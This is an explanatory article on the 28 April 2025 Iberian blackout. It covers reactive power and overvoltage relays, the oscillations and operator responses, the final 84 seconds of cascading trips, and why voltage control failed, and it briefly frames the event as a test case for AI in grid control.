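# The 2025 Iberian blackout: how automatic protection spread the failure, and what this implies for AI in grid control

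## How a grid holds its voltage and when protection disconnects a plant

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off all electricity supply in mainland Spain and Portugal. Shortly after 12:30, rising voltage in Spain made power plants disconnect automatically, one after another. Both grids collapsed about half a minute after the first large disconnection. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

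The blackout can serve as a test case for judging whether an AI system should be allowed to change grid settings. Automatic devices spread the failure faster than operators could act, and handing decisions to software looks most attractive in that situation. Investigators have also published the timing in enough detail to examine, step by step, what data such software could have had and what it could have changed. None of them blames AI for the blackout.

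### Active power, reactive power and voltage

The grid carries alternating current, in which voltage and current swing back and forth 50 times a second. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the part of the flow that does work, such as turning a motor or heating a room. Reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), does no net work. It flows back and forth between equipment and the grid because coils and capacitors store energy, in magnetic and electric fields respectively, and return it a fraction of a second later. By convention, a coil absorbs reactive power and a capacitor injects it. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

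Operators monitor frequency and voltage, which behave differently. Frequency depends on the balance of active power. An annex to the Spanish government's report on the blackout explains that frequency falls below 50 hertz (cycles per second) when generation is less than consumption, and rises when there is a surplus. The interconnected grid from Portugal to Turkey shares a single frequency. Its synchronous generators, the rotating machines in hydro, gas, nuclear and similar plants, turn in step, so a shortage in one country slows the machines in every other.

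Voltage has no such common value. Two engineers at Vanderbilt University who modelled the event, Albustami and Taha (2026), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give a formula for the reactive power that enters a line. Leaving out what the line itself produces, and assuming a small difference in phase between its ends, it comes down to

Q ≈ V₁(V₁ − V₂) / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends and X is the line's reactance, which grows with its length. Reactive power moves along the line only if the voltages at the ends differ, and pushing a lot of it over a long distance takes a large difference. A device that absorbs reactive power in Catalonia therefore does little about a high voltage in Andalusia. For the same reason Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's high-voltage grid, spreads the power stations it schedules for voltage control across the regions.

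Lines also affect the voltage themselves. A high-voltage line behaves partly like a coil and partly like a capacitor, and the reactive power it absorbs on balance is approximately

Q ≈ X·I² − B·V²

with I the current and B a constant of the line that describes its capacitor-like side. The first term depends on how much power the line carries. The second, known as line charging, is there whenever the line is live. If the current halves, the first term falls to a quarter of its former size while the charging stays the same, and a line that absorbed reactive power under heavy load may start to inject it. This is why a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage. It is also why two ordinary operating measures push the voltage up. Reducing exports takes current off the lines, and switching in additional lines adds charging and spreads the same power more thinly. Red Eléctrica did both in the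 last half hour before the collapse, for good reasons that had to do with oscillations.

Engineers state voltages either in kilovolts (kV) or "per unit", as a fraction of the grid's nominal voltage. Spain's main transmission grid has a nominal voltage of 400 kV. Its upper operating limit is the legal maximum of 435 kV, or 435 / 400 = 1.0875 per unit. Portugal's upper limit is 420 kV, or 1.05 per unit. The government's annex gives Spain's lower limit as 380 kV, while Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives 375 kV. Under 2021 agreements between Red Eléctrica and the companies that run the local distribution grids, voltages up to 420 kV count as normal, and voltages from 420 to 435 kV call for coordinated measures to lower them.

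### The devices that control voltage, and how fast they act

Nearly every method of controlling voltage works by changing how much reactive power equipment injects or absorbs. In an emergency, the important difference between the methods is speed. Most of the times below are typical values from Albustami and Taha. The time for manual switching is the delay that Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) assume in their simulations in *The Race between Protection and Control*. The last row gives the start-up time for a gas plant that Red Eléctrica selected on the day of the blackout.

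| Device | How it acts on the voltage | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter in voltage control mode | The power electronics of a solar, wind or battery plant adjust its reactive power | Tens to a few hundred milliseconds |
| STATCOM (static synchronous compensator) | Power electronics installed in the grid purely to inject or absorb reactive power | Typically within 100 milliseconds |
| Synchronous generator | A regulator changes the magnetising current in the rotor | A few hundred milliseconds |
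| Transformer tap changer | Changes the ratio between the windings, one step at a time | 30 to 120 seconds before each step, plus the mechanical movement |
| Manually switched shunt reactor | An operator connects a large coil, which absorbs reactive power | 30 seconds or more |
| Additional gas plant | Starts up and joins the grid as a synchronous generator | About an hour and a half |

The first three devices in that table finish acting within a second, before the others have begun. Shunt reactors have another drawback. According to the government's annex, they are either on or off, so the operator cannot use them to adjust voltage gradually. Somebody has to connect a reactor, but once connected it absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, in proportion to the square of the voltage. At 435 kV it absorbs about 18% more than at 400 kV.

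A device with a fast rated response is also little help if it has no capacity left or is in the wrong control mode. A synchronous generator lowers the voltage by reducing its magnetising current, but if that current gets too low, the generator can fall out of step with the grid. A limiter stops the reduction before that happens, and from then on the generator cannot absorb any more reactive power, however high the voltage goes. A converter station on a direct-current link can support the voltage in some control modes but not in others. A region's total reactive capability can therefore be large even when little of it would respond in time.

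For solar and wind plants the control mode decides almost everything. A plant in voltage control mode compares the local voltage with a target and changes its reactive power to bring the two closer, within the limits of its equipment. A plant at fixed power factor keeps its reactive power in a set ratio to its active power and takes no account of the voltage at all. The ratio follows from the power factor (pf):

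Q = P × tan(arccos pf)

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant's reactive power is about 0.203 times its active power. A solar plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs reactive power at that setting therefore absorbs about 20 MVAr, and this amount doesn't change if the voltage climbs. If the owner then cuts production to 50 MW because the market price has dropped, absorption falls to about 10 MVAr. This has the same effect on the grid as injecting 10 MVAr when the voltage is already too high. Inverters can make such a cut within seconds. In voltage control mode, the same plant would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

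In April 2025 Spanish rules required conventional power stations, but not renewable plants, to control voltage. Renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, although according to the government's report they had been technically able to control voltage for years.

### What an overvoltage relay does

If the controls fail to hold the voltage, protection devices disconnect equipment from the grid. An overvoltage relay automatically disconnects equipment, or "trips" it, when the voltage it measures stays above a threshold for a set time. Equipment other than power plants, such as data centres, has similar protection. Albustami and colleagues mention a fault in July 2024 after which about 1,500 MW of data centre load disconnected from a grid because the voltage had left the permitted band.

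Two of the three settings that describe such a relay are its threshold, for example 1.10 per unit, and its delay. When the voltage reaches the threshold, the relay "picks up", meaning it starts a timer, and it trips if the timer runs for the full delay. Albustami and colleagues study delays from zero to one second. The upper end matches a North American standard that requires inverter-based plants to stay connected for one second above 1.10 per unit. They use delays of 0.16 seconds or less to represent faster equipment protection.

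Many relays reset their timer only when the voltage has dropped some way below the threshold. With a threshold of 1.10 per unit and a reset level at 98% of it, the voltage has to fall below 1.078 before the timer returns to zero. If a plant was running at 1.09 when a disturbance lifted it over the threshold, a return to 1.09 would not stop the timer, and the plant would still disconnect unless the voltage fell below 1.078 before the timer ran out.

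Outsiders most easily overlook the setting for where a relay measures voltage. It often measures inside the plant, on the low-voltage side of the transformer that links the plant to the grid, where the voltage can differ from that on the transmission line. In per unit, the plant-side voltage is roughly the grid voltage divided by the transformer's ratio. Suppose the transmission grid is at 428 kV, or 1.07 per unit, which is inside the Spanish limit, and the transformer's tap is still at 0.97, a position chosen earlier in the day when the grid voltage was low. The relay then measures 1.07 / 0.97 = 1.103 per unit and picks up. (This calculation ignores the voltage change across the transformer itself, which can be several hundredths of a per unit.) The tap changer could correct the ratio, but each step takes at least half a minute, while the relay may act in less than a second.

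So a plant can trip on overvoltage while every transmission voltage on the control room's screens is acceptable. Albustami and Taha point out that control rooms often don't measure the voltage at the relay, and that operators would have to calculate it from the transformer's ratio, which they may not know either. An AI system working from the control room's data would lack the same information.

An overvoltage relay is designed to protect the plant's equipment and the people near it, not the grid. It uses only the local voltage and a timer, so it doesn't account for whether the plant is helping to lower the voltage nearby. If the plant was absorbing 50 MVAr of reactive power, the trip removes that absorption and the voltage at nearby plants rises. Relays that all work as their owners set them can therefore collectively make an overvoltage worse.

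Connection rules exist partly to limit this conflict, by requiring plants to tolerate some overvoltage before disconnecting. In Spain, plants on the 400 kV grid must stay connected indefinitely up to 435 kV and for 60 minutes up to 440 kV, which is 1.10 per unit. The overvoltage margin is the gap between the voltage a relay measures and the voltage at which it trips. Spain's upper operating limit is only 5 kV below the top of the 60-minute band, and ENTSO-E's investigators found that many plants' settings departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

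### Inertia, synchronism, load shedding and tight coupling

Much of the early public argument about the blackout concerned inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating machines to a change of speed. When a large plant disconnects, the energy stored in the spinning rotors of the others covers the shortfall for a moment, so the frequency falls more slowly and automatic controls have time to respond. Solar and wind plants with ordinary inverters contribute no inertia, although newer inverter designs can imitate it. Inertia steadies frequency but does not absorb reactive power, so it does not correct high voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the European investigators' conclusion that even significantly more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

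Generators on a grid are in synchronism when they all turn in step. If the machines in one region slow down and slip behind the rest, they lose synchronism. Large, damaging currents then surge across the lines between that region and the rest of the grid, and protection opens those lines. Once separated, the region has to balance its own generation and consumption.

Load shedding is the main automatic defence at that stage. Relays disconnect blocks of consumers when the frequency falls below set levels, which brings consumption closer to the remaining generation. This works well against a shortage of active power, but it can make high voltage worse because voltage tends to rise when the lines carry less load.

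The last term, "tight coupling", comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about accidents in nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. He borrowed it from mechanics, where it means that two parts have no slack between them, so whatever happens to one directly affects the other. A table in his book *Normal Accidents* lists the distinguishing features of tightly coupled systems: processing cannot wait, the order of steps is fixed, and buffers and substitutes have to be designed in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise buffers and substitutes. Perrow treated coupling as separate from complexity, which concerns interactions that nobody foresaw.

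A grid at high voltage is tightly coupled because one plant's trip raises the voltage at the next plant's relay almost instantly, and the next trip may follow within a second. Neither an operator nor a program can find a spare reactor in that time. They can use only equipment that is already connected, in the right mode and with capacity to spare. For an AI system, this suggests that decisions made minutes or hours earlier about which plants run and in what mode may matter more than reaction speed in the final seconds.

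### Who investigated

Three investigations supply most of the evidence. The Spanish government set up a committee on 30 April 2025, two days after the blackout, with one working group on grid operation and another on cybersecurity, and the cabinet approved its report on 17 June, according to Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren of Comillas university. Companies gave the committee their data voluntarily, and the public version of the report redacts the names of many plants. Red Eléctrica published its own report on 18 June, as the operating rules require after a major incident. The company knows the grid better than anyone, but it was running the grid at the time and has an interest in where the blame falls. The third investigation was by a European expert panel that ENTSO-E convened. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a web page on the panel's work, dates the panel's start to 12 May 2025 and lists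 49 members from grid companies, regulators and regional coordination centres. Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese and French counterparts, REN and RTE, had experts on the panel, but its two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout did not affect. The panel issued a factual report on 3 October 2025 and its final report, with root causes and recommendations, on 20 March 2026. It left legal responsibility to the national authorities.

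## The sequence of events on 28 April 2025

Monday 28 April 2025 began as an ordinary spring day for the Spanish grid, with mild, sunny weather and low demand. Solar plants started producing at about 07:15 (all times are Spanish local time). Prices in the previous day's auction averaged €18.50 per megawatt-hour, less than a third of the 2024 average, and were zero or negative for the hours around midday, according to the Spanish government's report. Exports grew as prices fell. They reached up to 5,000 MW, according to *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, an account of the European panel's factual report in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

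Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten nuclear and gas units around the country for voltage control. On the evening of 27 April one of them, in the south-west, broke down, and its owner withdrew it until the end of 29 April. Red Eléctrica replaced it with another unit for part of the night. On the morning of 28 April the company repeated its security assessment and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation to a workshop of grid engineers.

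### Voltage swings before noon

Until 06:00 the voltage on the 400 kV grid varied by less than 5 kV. It became more variable from about 09:00. After 10:30 the swings were large, and the voltage in one part of the grid soon came close to the 435 kV limit. Around 11:00 it dropped to about 10 kV below the nominal 400 kV, and between 11:04 and 11:09 it climbed by about 30 kV at some substations. During the climb, transformers that supply the railway tripped at two substations in Zaragoza province, although the transmission voltage was within its permitted range. Red Eléctrica later described this as a possible prelude to what happened elsewhere after 12:30.

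Sources disagree about whether there were warning signs that morning. Red Eléctrica says nothing at noon could have "remotely predicted" what followed. Rouco (2026) disagrees in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*. He measured how fast the voltage was changing and found unstable episodes on 22 and 24 April and on the morning of the 28th, but none after the blackout. Neither side is neutral, and two large power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned Rouco's work. But the government committee found that several companies had contacted Red Eléctrica's control room that morning to ask about the voltage, and some called the swings atypical. The voltage stayed within the operating limits all morning, so an alarm set to those limits would not have gone off before noon.

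The committee also lists five small grid oscillations between 05:49 and 11:23, at about 0.2 hertz, or one swing every five seconds. They moved the voltage by 7 kV at most and died out. In response, Red Eléctrica connected three of the many 400 kV lines that were out of service, at 11:08, 11:17 and 11:20. By Rouco's count, about 35% of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain, measured by length, was disconnected at 09:00, mostly because operators had opened lines to keep the voltage down.

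### The 0.63 Hz oscillation, 12:03 to 12:08

On a large grid, the machines in one region can swing against those in another. One group speeds up slightly while the other slows down, and then they change places, and the power on the lines between them swings too. Engineers describe how quickly this dies away with a damping ratio, ζ. Each swing is smaller than the one before it by the factor

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

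At noon Red Eléctrica estimated the damping of the 0.2 Hz oscillation at 20%, so each swing would be about 28% as large as the last. At 5%, the minimum in Spain's operating rules, the figure is 73%. Swings stay the same size at zero damping and grow when damping is negative.

At 12:03 a much stronger oscillation began, at 0.63 Hz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. It lasted 4 minutes and 42 seconds. At two substations in Extremadura, in western Spain, the voltage swung by more than 31 kV from peak to trough, and at one of them, Almaraz, it briefly fell just below 375 kV. The power flowing to France swung by about 470 MW. Instruments as far away as Freiburg in Germany detected the oscillation. During it, the damping of the slower 0.2 Hz oscillation fell from 20% to 5%.

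This was a forced oscillation, meaning that a piece of equipment kept driving it. The expert panel traced it to a power-electronic converter in southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report. Red Eléctrica points more specifically to a solar plant in Badajoz province that was producing about 250 MW and oscillating strongly while neighbouring plants were not. The company could not identify the fault inside the plant, and it says the oscillation "possibly" started there.

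### The 0.2 Hz oscillation, 12:19 to 12:22

The 0.63 Hz oscillation came back at 12:16, with the voltage moving between 380 and 405 kV in the worst-affected places. Three minutes later, a slower oscillation of about 0.2 Hz took over. This was the East-Centre-West mode, well known to European grid operators, in which the whole Iberian Peninsula swings as one block against the rest of the continent. Its power swings were larger than those of the first oscillation, with a swing of 1,480 MW on the French border, according to Rouco. The voltage at Almaraz moved by up to 28 kV. Maio notes in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation based on the factual report, that the damping turned negative at around 12:19, so the swings briefly grew.

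Red Eléctrica later found that this second disturbance had also started at 0.6 Hz, before the 0.2 Hz oscillation appeared. That would fit a solar plant setting off the larger oscillation, but Power Magazine's summary describes the 0.2 Hz event as a classic oscillation between regions and attributes its severity to weak damping on the Spanish side.

### What the operators did

Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart, RTE, followed their agreed protocol for oscillations both times. The figures below come from Red Eléctrica, except the count of lines, which is Rouco's.

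| Measure | First oscillation | Second oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled exports to France | Cut by 800 MW, to 1,500 MW | Cut by a further 500 MW, to 1,000 MW |
| Scheduled exports to Portugal | Reduction planned once the swings had stopped | Cut from 2,545 to 2,000 MW |
| 400 kV lines | Several connected | More connected, 11 in all between 12:00 and 12:30 |
| Direct-current link to France | Switched to a constant 1,000 MW towards France | Left at 1,000 MW |
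| Shunt reactors | Some disconnected, because the voltage was low | More disconnected from 12:16, then reconnected from 12:22 |

The reasoning behind the first three measures follows from the formula for the active power that flows between two regions:

P ≈ (V₁V₂ / X) × sin δ

Here X is the reactance of the lines between the regions, and δ is the angle by which the exporting region's machines run ahead of the others. If the Iberian machines drift further ahead, more power flows out of the peninsula, which slows them down. This restoring effect is proportional to cos δ / X. Exporting less reduces δ and so increases cos δ, while connecting more lines in parallel reduces X, so both measures couple the two regions more strongly.

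Grid operators switched the direct-current link to constant-power mode. Until then its controls had imitated an ordinary AC line, so its power rose and fell with the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. In the new mode its power did not respond to the swings or to other changes on the grid, so the link kept sending 1,000 MW to France while the Spanish grid was collapsing.

Both oscillations stopped. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Washington State University and American grid organisations, gives estimates of the damping during both events. It rose from near zero in each case, to about 6% by 12:08 for the first oscillation and about 4% by 12:21 for the second.

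It is harder to establish how much of this the operators achieved, at least for the first oscillation. ENTSO-E calls their measures successful, but Red Eléctrica concluded that a plant was driving the 0.63 Hz oscillation and that the oscillation ended once the plant stabilised. The operators also took several measures at nearly the same time, so the recordings cannot separate the effect of the lines from that of lower exports. Model tests suggest that the lines did help. In a standard four-machine test system, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues increased the number of connecting lines from two to four. Damping rose from 2.4% to 6.2% when the lines carried about 500 MW, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% when they carried 85 MW. Spain was exporting heavily at noon, the condition in which extra lines help most.

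Everyone who investigated agrees that the measures had the side effect of raising the voltage. Extra lines raised it at once, while the export cuts raised it more gradually as plants moved to their new schedules. Red Eléctrica adds that the balancing energy market picks the cheapest offers anywhere in the country, and that this time they came mainly from solar plants in the south, far from the French border. None of this looked dangerous at the time, because the voltage had been too low during the swings. Removing shunt reactors was a reasonable response to 375 kV, but it left less equipment absorbing reactive power 15 minutes later.

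### Ten minutes of rising voltage, 12:22 to 12:32

After the second oscillation died out, the voltage was between 390 and 420 kV, according to an earlier Modern Power Systems article on the panel's interim findings. It then began to climb. Scheduled exports now totalled 3,800 MW: 1,000 MW to France, 2,000 MW to Portugal and 800 MW to Morocco.

Operators at Red Eléctrica started reconnecting shunt reactors at 12:22. They could also see that the local distribution grids were sending about 760 MVAr of reactive power into the transmission grid and drawing about 845 MW more active power than expected. Red Eléctrica later attributed 152 MW of this extra draw to plants above 1 MW, which report their output to the company, and nearly 700 MW to smaller installations such as rooftop solar panels. It receives no measurements from the smaller installations, so it inferred their share from the remainder.

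The control room also decided to bring in more conventional generation, mainly in the south, and chose a gas plant in Andalusia that could reach its minimum output by 14:00. At about the same time, a company reported that one of its nuclear plants was having large oscillations and might trip, and Red Eléctrica asked for a second gas plant, in the north, to get ready. That plant could have joined the grid at 15:00.

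These were the last minutes in which people had time to make decisions. The operators had recognised that they were short of voltage control and ordered more, but the nearest plant needed an hour and a half to come online and the grid collapsed within about ten minutes. Meanwhile, the agreed cut in exports to France, under way since 12:22, continued, and the cut in exports to Portugal began at 12:27. At 12:30 all voltages were between 375 and 435 kV and rising.

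### The last 84 seconds

The expert panel starts its account of the incident itself at 12:32:00, when the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV and there were no noticeable oscillations. The table uses the panel's figures. Its last column shows which generation losses make up the published total of "more than 2.5 GW".

| Time | Event | Size | In the 2.5 GW total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants at fixed power factor reduce their output | About 500 MW | No |
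| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW | Yes |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Net load on the distribution grids rises | About 317 MW | Yes |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off the plants behind it | 355 MW | Yes |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants trip at two substations near Badajoz | 727 MW | Yes |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW | Yes |
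| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | | |
| 12:33:20 | The AC link to Morocco opens | | |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France open | | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France is lost and the grid collapses | | |

The panel's summaries do not list the items in the total, but they are almost certainly the five entries marked "yes", which add up to 2,535 MW. Gouverneur also puts the loss before the three groups of trips at about 525 MW, which is 208 plus 317. The total therefore excludes the 500 MW reduction by large plants, presumably because those plants stayed connected and only produced less. Part of that reduction was planned, since plants were moving to new schedules. With the reduction included, Spain had about 3,000 MW less generation at 12:33:18 than at 12:32:00.

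The flow to France provides an independent check on the first three entries, which add up to 1,025 MW. Red Eléctrica measured exports of about 1,500 MW at 12:32:00 and about 450 MW just before the Granada trip, a fall of about 1,050 MW.

Two of these figures are uncertain. The 317 MW is a rise in net load. Some of it came from rooftop solar panels disconnecting, but some may have been a real increase in consumption rather than lost generation. The 928 MW for the third group of trips may be too low. The way the frequency fell implies a loss of more than 1,100 MW, but the individual plants on Red Eléctrica's list add up to only 834 MW.

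The decline was smooth until 12:32:57, when protection disconnected the Granada transformer while its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, well within limits. The plants connected through it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. The voltage there then rose to 424 kV, and exports to France fell to almost zero.

For about 19 seconds no other large plant tripped. At 12:33:16.460 a line carrying 582 MW from plants near Badajoz disconnected. The last control-room readings from the line's substation were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, just under the limit. Another reading, taken at the moment of the trip, was 435.4 kV, but the loss of the plants may already have affected it. A solar plant producing 145 MW at a second substation tripped 0.36 seconds later. A third group of trips began about half a second after that and ended within 650 milliseconds. The largest part, 550 MW, was in Seville province.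 Overvoltage protection caused some of these trips, and others had no established cause when the panel published its factual report.

Up to this point no plant in Portugal had disconnected. From 12:33:18 the voltage in southern Spain rose sharply, Portugal's voltage followed, and generators kept disconnecting. Imports from France had to make up the difference. At 12:33:19.620 Spain was importing 3,807 MW from France, less than 80 seconds after it had been exporting 1,500 MW. The Iberian machines were slowing down and falling behind those in France, so the angle δ in the formula above was growing in the opposite direction. Past 90 degrees, a wider angle brings in less power, so the machines fall further behind.

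The link to Morocco disconnected because the frequency was too low. A second later, at 12:33:21.535, protection against loss of synchronism opened the AC lines to France. By then automatic load shedding was already disconnecting pumps and consumers in Spain and Portugal, and the frequency was 48.46 Hz by Red Eléctrica's account. Four nuclear units and two gas units tripped within about two seconds of that. The voltage on one line in the south-west passed 480 kV, and a second later, at 12:33:23.960, the direct-current link to France stopped. By 12:33:27.3 the voltage across the 400 kV grid was below 1 kV.

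The panel recorded no overvoltage violation in Spain when it scored the incident on the European severity scale, even though overvoltage caused the blackout. The scale counts an overvoltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, and the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds. The oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. A March 2026 post on the blog gruizlegal reproduces this scoring from the final report.

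### Scale and restoration

Demand in mainland Spain was about 25,000 MW before the collapse, according to Rouco, and all of it lost supply. Power Magazine reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, while Rouco gives 60 million. Trains, traffic signals and telecommunications were disrupted across much of the peninsula, according to Power Magazine. France lost only about 7 MW of consumption and one nuclear plant, which tripped. According to AEA, an energy website, restoration began at 12:44 with hydropower plants that can start without outside supply, and France and Morocco sent power across the borders. Several attempts to rebuild the grid from local plants failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise these regions from their neighbours. Portugal reconnected to Spain at 18:36 and restored its whole transmission grid at 00:22 on 29 April.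 Spain restored its transmission grid at about 04:00 and 99.95% of demand by 07:00. The longest local outages lasted about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

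## Why voltage control did not stop the rise

In the 57 seconds before the Granada transformer tripped, voltage rose at an almost constant rate across the whole Spanish transmission grid. For example, the Spanish government's report shows it rising from 413 to 428 kV at Olmedilla, in central Spain, and from 411 to 424 kV at Arroyo de San Serván, in Extremadura. Distribution grid operators also recorded rises in that minute. Only small plants had disconnected by then, so trips of large plants cannot explain this rise. The explanation starts with how much reactive power the grid was absorbing and which equipment was absorbing it.

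### The reactive power balance in the south

Albustami and Taha cite the main figures from the expert panel's final report. They describe southern Spain just before the rise.

| Equipment | Reactive power absorbed | Response to a rising voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants at fixed power factor | About 2,300 MVAr | None, because absorption follows the plant's output |
| Connected shunt reactors | About 1,300 MVAr | A small automatic increase |
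| Conventional plants | 74 MVAr | Automatic, in under a second, up to each machine's limit |
| Shunt reactors out of service | None, with a capacity of about 2,700 MVAr | None until an operator connects them |

Total reactive power absorption was about 3,700 MVAr. Renewable plants provided 63% of it, reactors 35% and conventional plants 2%. Renewables therefore contributed most to keeping the voltage down, which is easy to miss in arguments about whether solar power caused the blackout. However, they did not adjust their absorption in response to the voltage.

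On an alternating-current grid, the reactive power that some equipment injects always equals the reactive power that other equipment absorbs. If some absorption is lost, the voltage changes until the two match again, and it changes less if nearby equipment absorbs more in response. A rise from 411 to 424 kV increases the absorption of reactors by about 6%, or some 80 MVAr on a base of 1,300. But line charging, which injects reactive power, grows at the same rate. Limiting the rise was therefore left to the conventional plants, which contributed only 74 MVAr, a very small amount for plants that were responsible for holding the voltage.

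Some of the surplus reactive power came from the distribution grids. Across the country, they were sending a net 760 MVAr into the transmission grid after the second oscillation. According to Red Eléctrica, 575 MVAr came from the Madrid area and 405 from Valencia, so the other areas together absorbed about 220. Neither Madrid nor Valencia is in the south-west, where the large plants later tripped, but the company says the injections also affected neighbouring areas.

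### Renewable plants at fixed power factor

When large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW after 12:32:00, the reactive power they absorbed fell in proportion. At a power factor of 0.98, the value that Albustami and Taha use, a plant absorbs 0.203 MVAr for each MW it produces, so the cut removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. That was more than all the conventional plants in the south were absorbing at the time.

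The true figure may be higher, because some plants absorbed more reactive power per megawatt. The plants connected through the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr while producing 355 MW, a ratio of 0.46, or a power factor of about 0.91. The 165 MVAr probably includes what the transformer and the plants' own lines absorbed. At that ratio, a cut of 500 MW would remove about 230 MVAr of absorption.

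The same arithmetic applies to the 1,845 MW of export cuts that operators ordered to damp the oscillations. If solar plants at a power factor of 0.98 had made the whole reduction, the grid would have lost about 375 MVAr of absorption over the half hour. The actual loss was smaller, because other plants took part and the changes were incomplete when the grid collapsed. But the cuts still removed some voltage support, because plants at a fixed power factor absorb less reactive power when they generate less.

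Fast changes in plant output made this worse. According to Red Eléctrica, plants covered by a 2020 ministerial order move to a new schedule in 100 to 120 seconds, while older renewable plants can do so in abrupt steps lasting seconds or even milliseconds. These steps finish before the balancing controls that would normally compensate have acted. Some generators had no ramp limit, and ENTSO-E compares the fastest changes to switching grid equipment on or off.

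Renewable, cogeneration and waste plants were mostly following the rules. A 2014 royal decree required them to keep to a set power factor, and Red Eléctrica found that they missed it in about 22% of cases. Most of the misses were at plants with low output, which seem to start absorbing reactive power only above a certain level of production. These plants would not have absorbed much anyway, so the misses probably mattered less than their frequency suggests.

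Industry associations say the owners could not have switched to voltage control on their own initiative. In a statement that Strategic Energy published after the factual report, the associations wrote that renewables "were not legally allowed to participate in voltage control" at the time. Red Eléctrica had proposed changing the rules, but the authorities did not approve a revised procedure until June 2025, after the blackout.

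### Conventional plants and procedure P.O. 7.4

An operating procedure from 2000, P.O. 7.4, made conventional generators above 30 MW responsible for controlling voltage. According to the Spanish government's report, 11 thermal plants with this duty (four nuclear, six gas and one coal) were connected at 12:30 on the day of the blackout, along with hydropower. Whether Red Eléctrica should have scheduled more of these thermal plants is a separate dispute.

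According to Albustami and Taha, the procedure had each generator calculate its own reactive power target, using a formula based on the voltage at its connection point, its installed power, and a reference voltage that Red Eléctrica published. Nobody sent the generator a reactive power order during operation. Red Eléctrica calculated afterwards what it should have delivered, for payments and monthly reports. Red Eléctrica used 12 samples per hour and counted the service as delivered if at least 9 met the requirement.

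If the samples are evenly spaced, they are five minutes apart, so the entire rise from 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 fits between two of them. A generator could also do nothing useful for ten minutes or more, missing three samples in a row, and still pass for that hour. The procedure did not state how fast a generator had to respond, and according to ENTSO-E, a generator that failed the 75% rule faced no economic consequence.

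On the morning of 28 April, several generators matched their reference in fewer than 75% of the samples. The expert panel published this but did not declare the generators non-compliant. ENTSO-E explains that some may have had exemptions, and the panel had no mandate to assign liability. According to Gouverneur, the Spanish regulator had also told the panel that the rule treats the reference as the service a generator must provide, but allows the generator to spend 25% of the time outside the permitted area. A gap between the measured and reference values at a particular moment therefore does not prove a breach.

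Red Eléctrica says much more bluntly that these generators failed to meet their obligations, and that the main ones in Andalusia, Extremadura and Castilla-La Mancha did not absorb the expected amount of reactive power during the final rise. It adds that they usually react only to large voltage deviations, which it takes as a sign that the plants' internal protection drives the response. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it had chosen which plants to run. But the panel's figure of 74 MVAr for the south supports the company's account, and Power Magazine's summary of the final report says that some plants seem to have kept the manufacturer's default settings instead of using the full range in the grid code.

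Control-room staff could not monitor in real time how far generators fell short of the reactive power they were supposed to supply, according to pv magazine's account of the final report. In a June press release, Red Eléctrica (2025) refers to an assumption that all the generating units satisfied the technical rules. The operator was thus relying on reactive power that it could check only after the event.

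It is less clear how much difference full compliance would have made in the last minute. A generator's fast voltage regulator works whether or not the generator is meeting its P.O. 7.4 target. The target determines the machine's starting point and the reactive power it settles at, which matter more over minutes. Albustami and Taha ran a related test in a simulated 2,000-node grid built to reproduce the blackout's mechanism. In their main run, a slow control loop pulled each conventional generator back to its original reactive power after a disturbance, to imitate generators that did not follow the rising voltage. The first solar or wind plant tripped after 15.2 seconds. When they removed the loop and let the fast regulators work freely, the first trip came after 19.7 seconds, and the simulated region still lost synchronism with its neighbours.

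The gain was only 4.5 seconds, but 5 of the 12 generators in the model were already at their absorption limit when the run began, so the run tested better control with little spare capacity to absorb reactive power. The real generators in the south were absorbing only 74 MVAr in total and may have been able to absorb far more.

### Shunt reactors switched by hand

The disconnected reactors' unused capacity is known, unlike that of the conventional plants. The 2,700 MVAr out of service was about 27 times what the grid lost when renewable output fell by 500 MW. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Albustami and Taha's wording leaves unclear whether the 2,700 MVAr was the national total or was all in the south. A national total would fit the 58% well and imply about 6,400 MVAr of reactors in the whole country. If it was all in the south, about a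 third of the reactor capacity there was connected.

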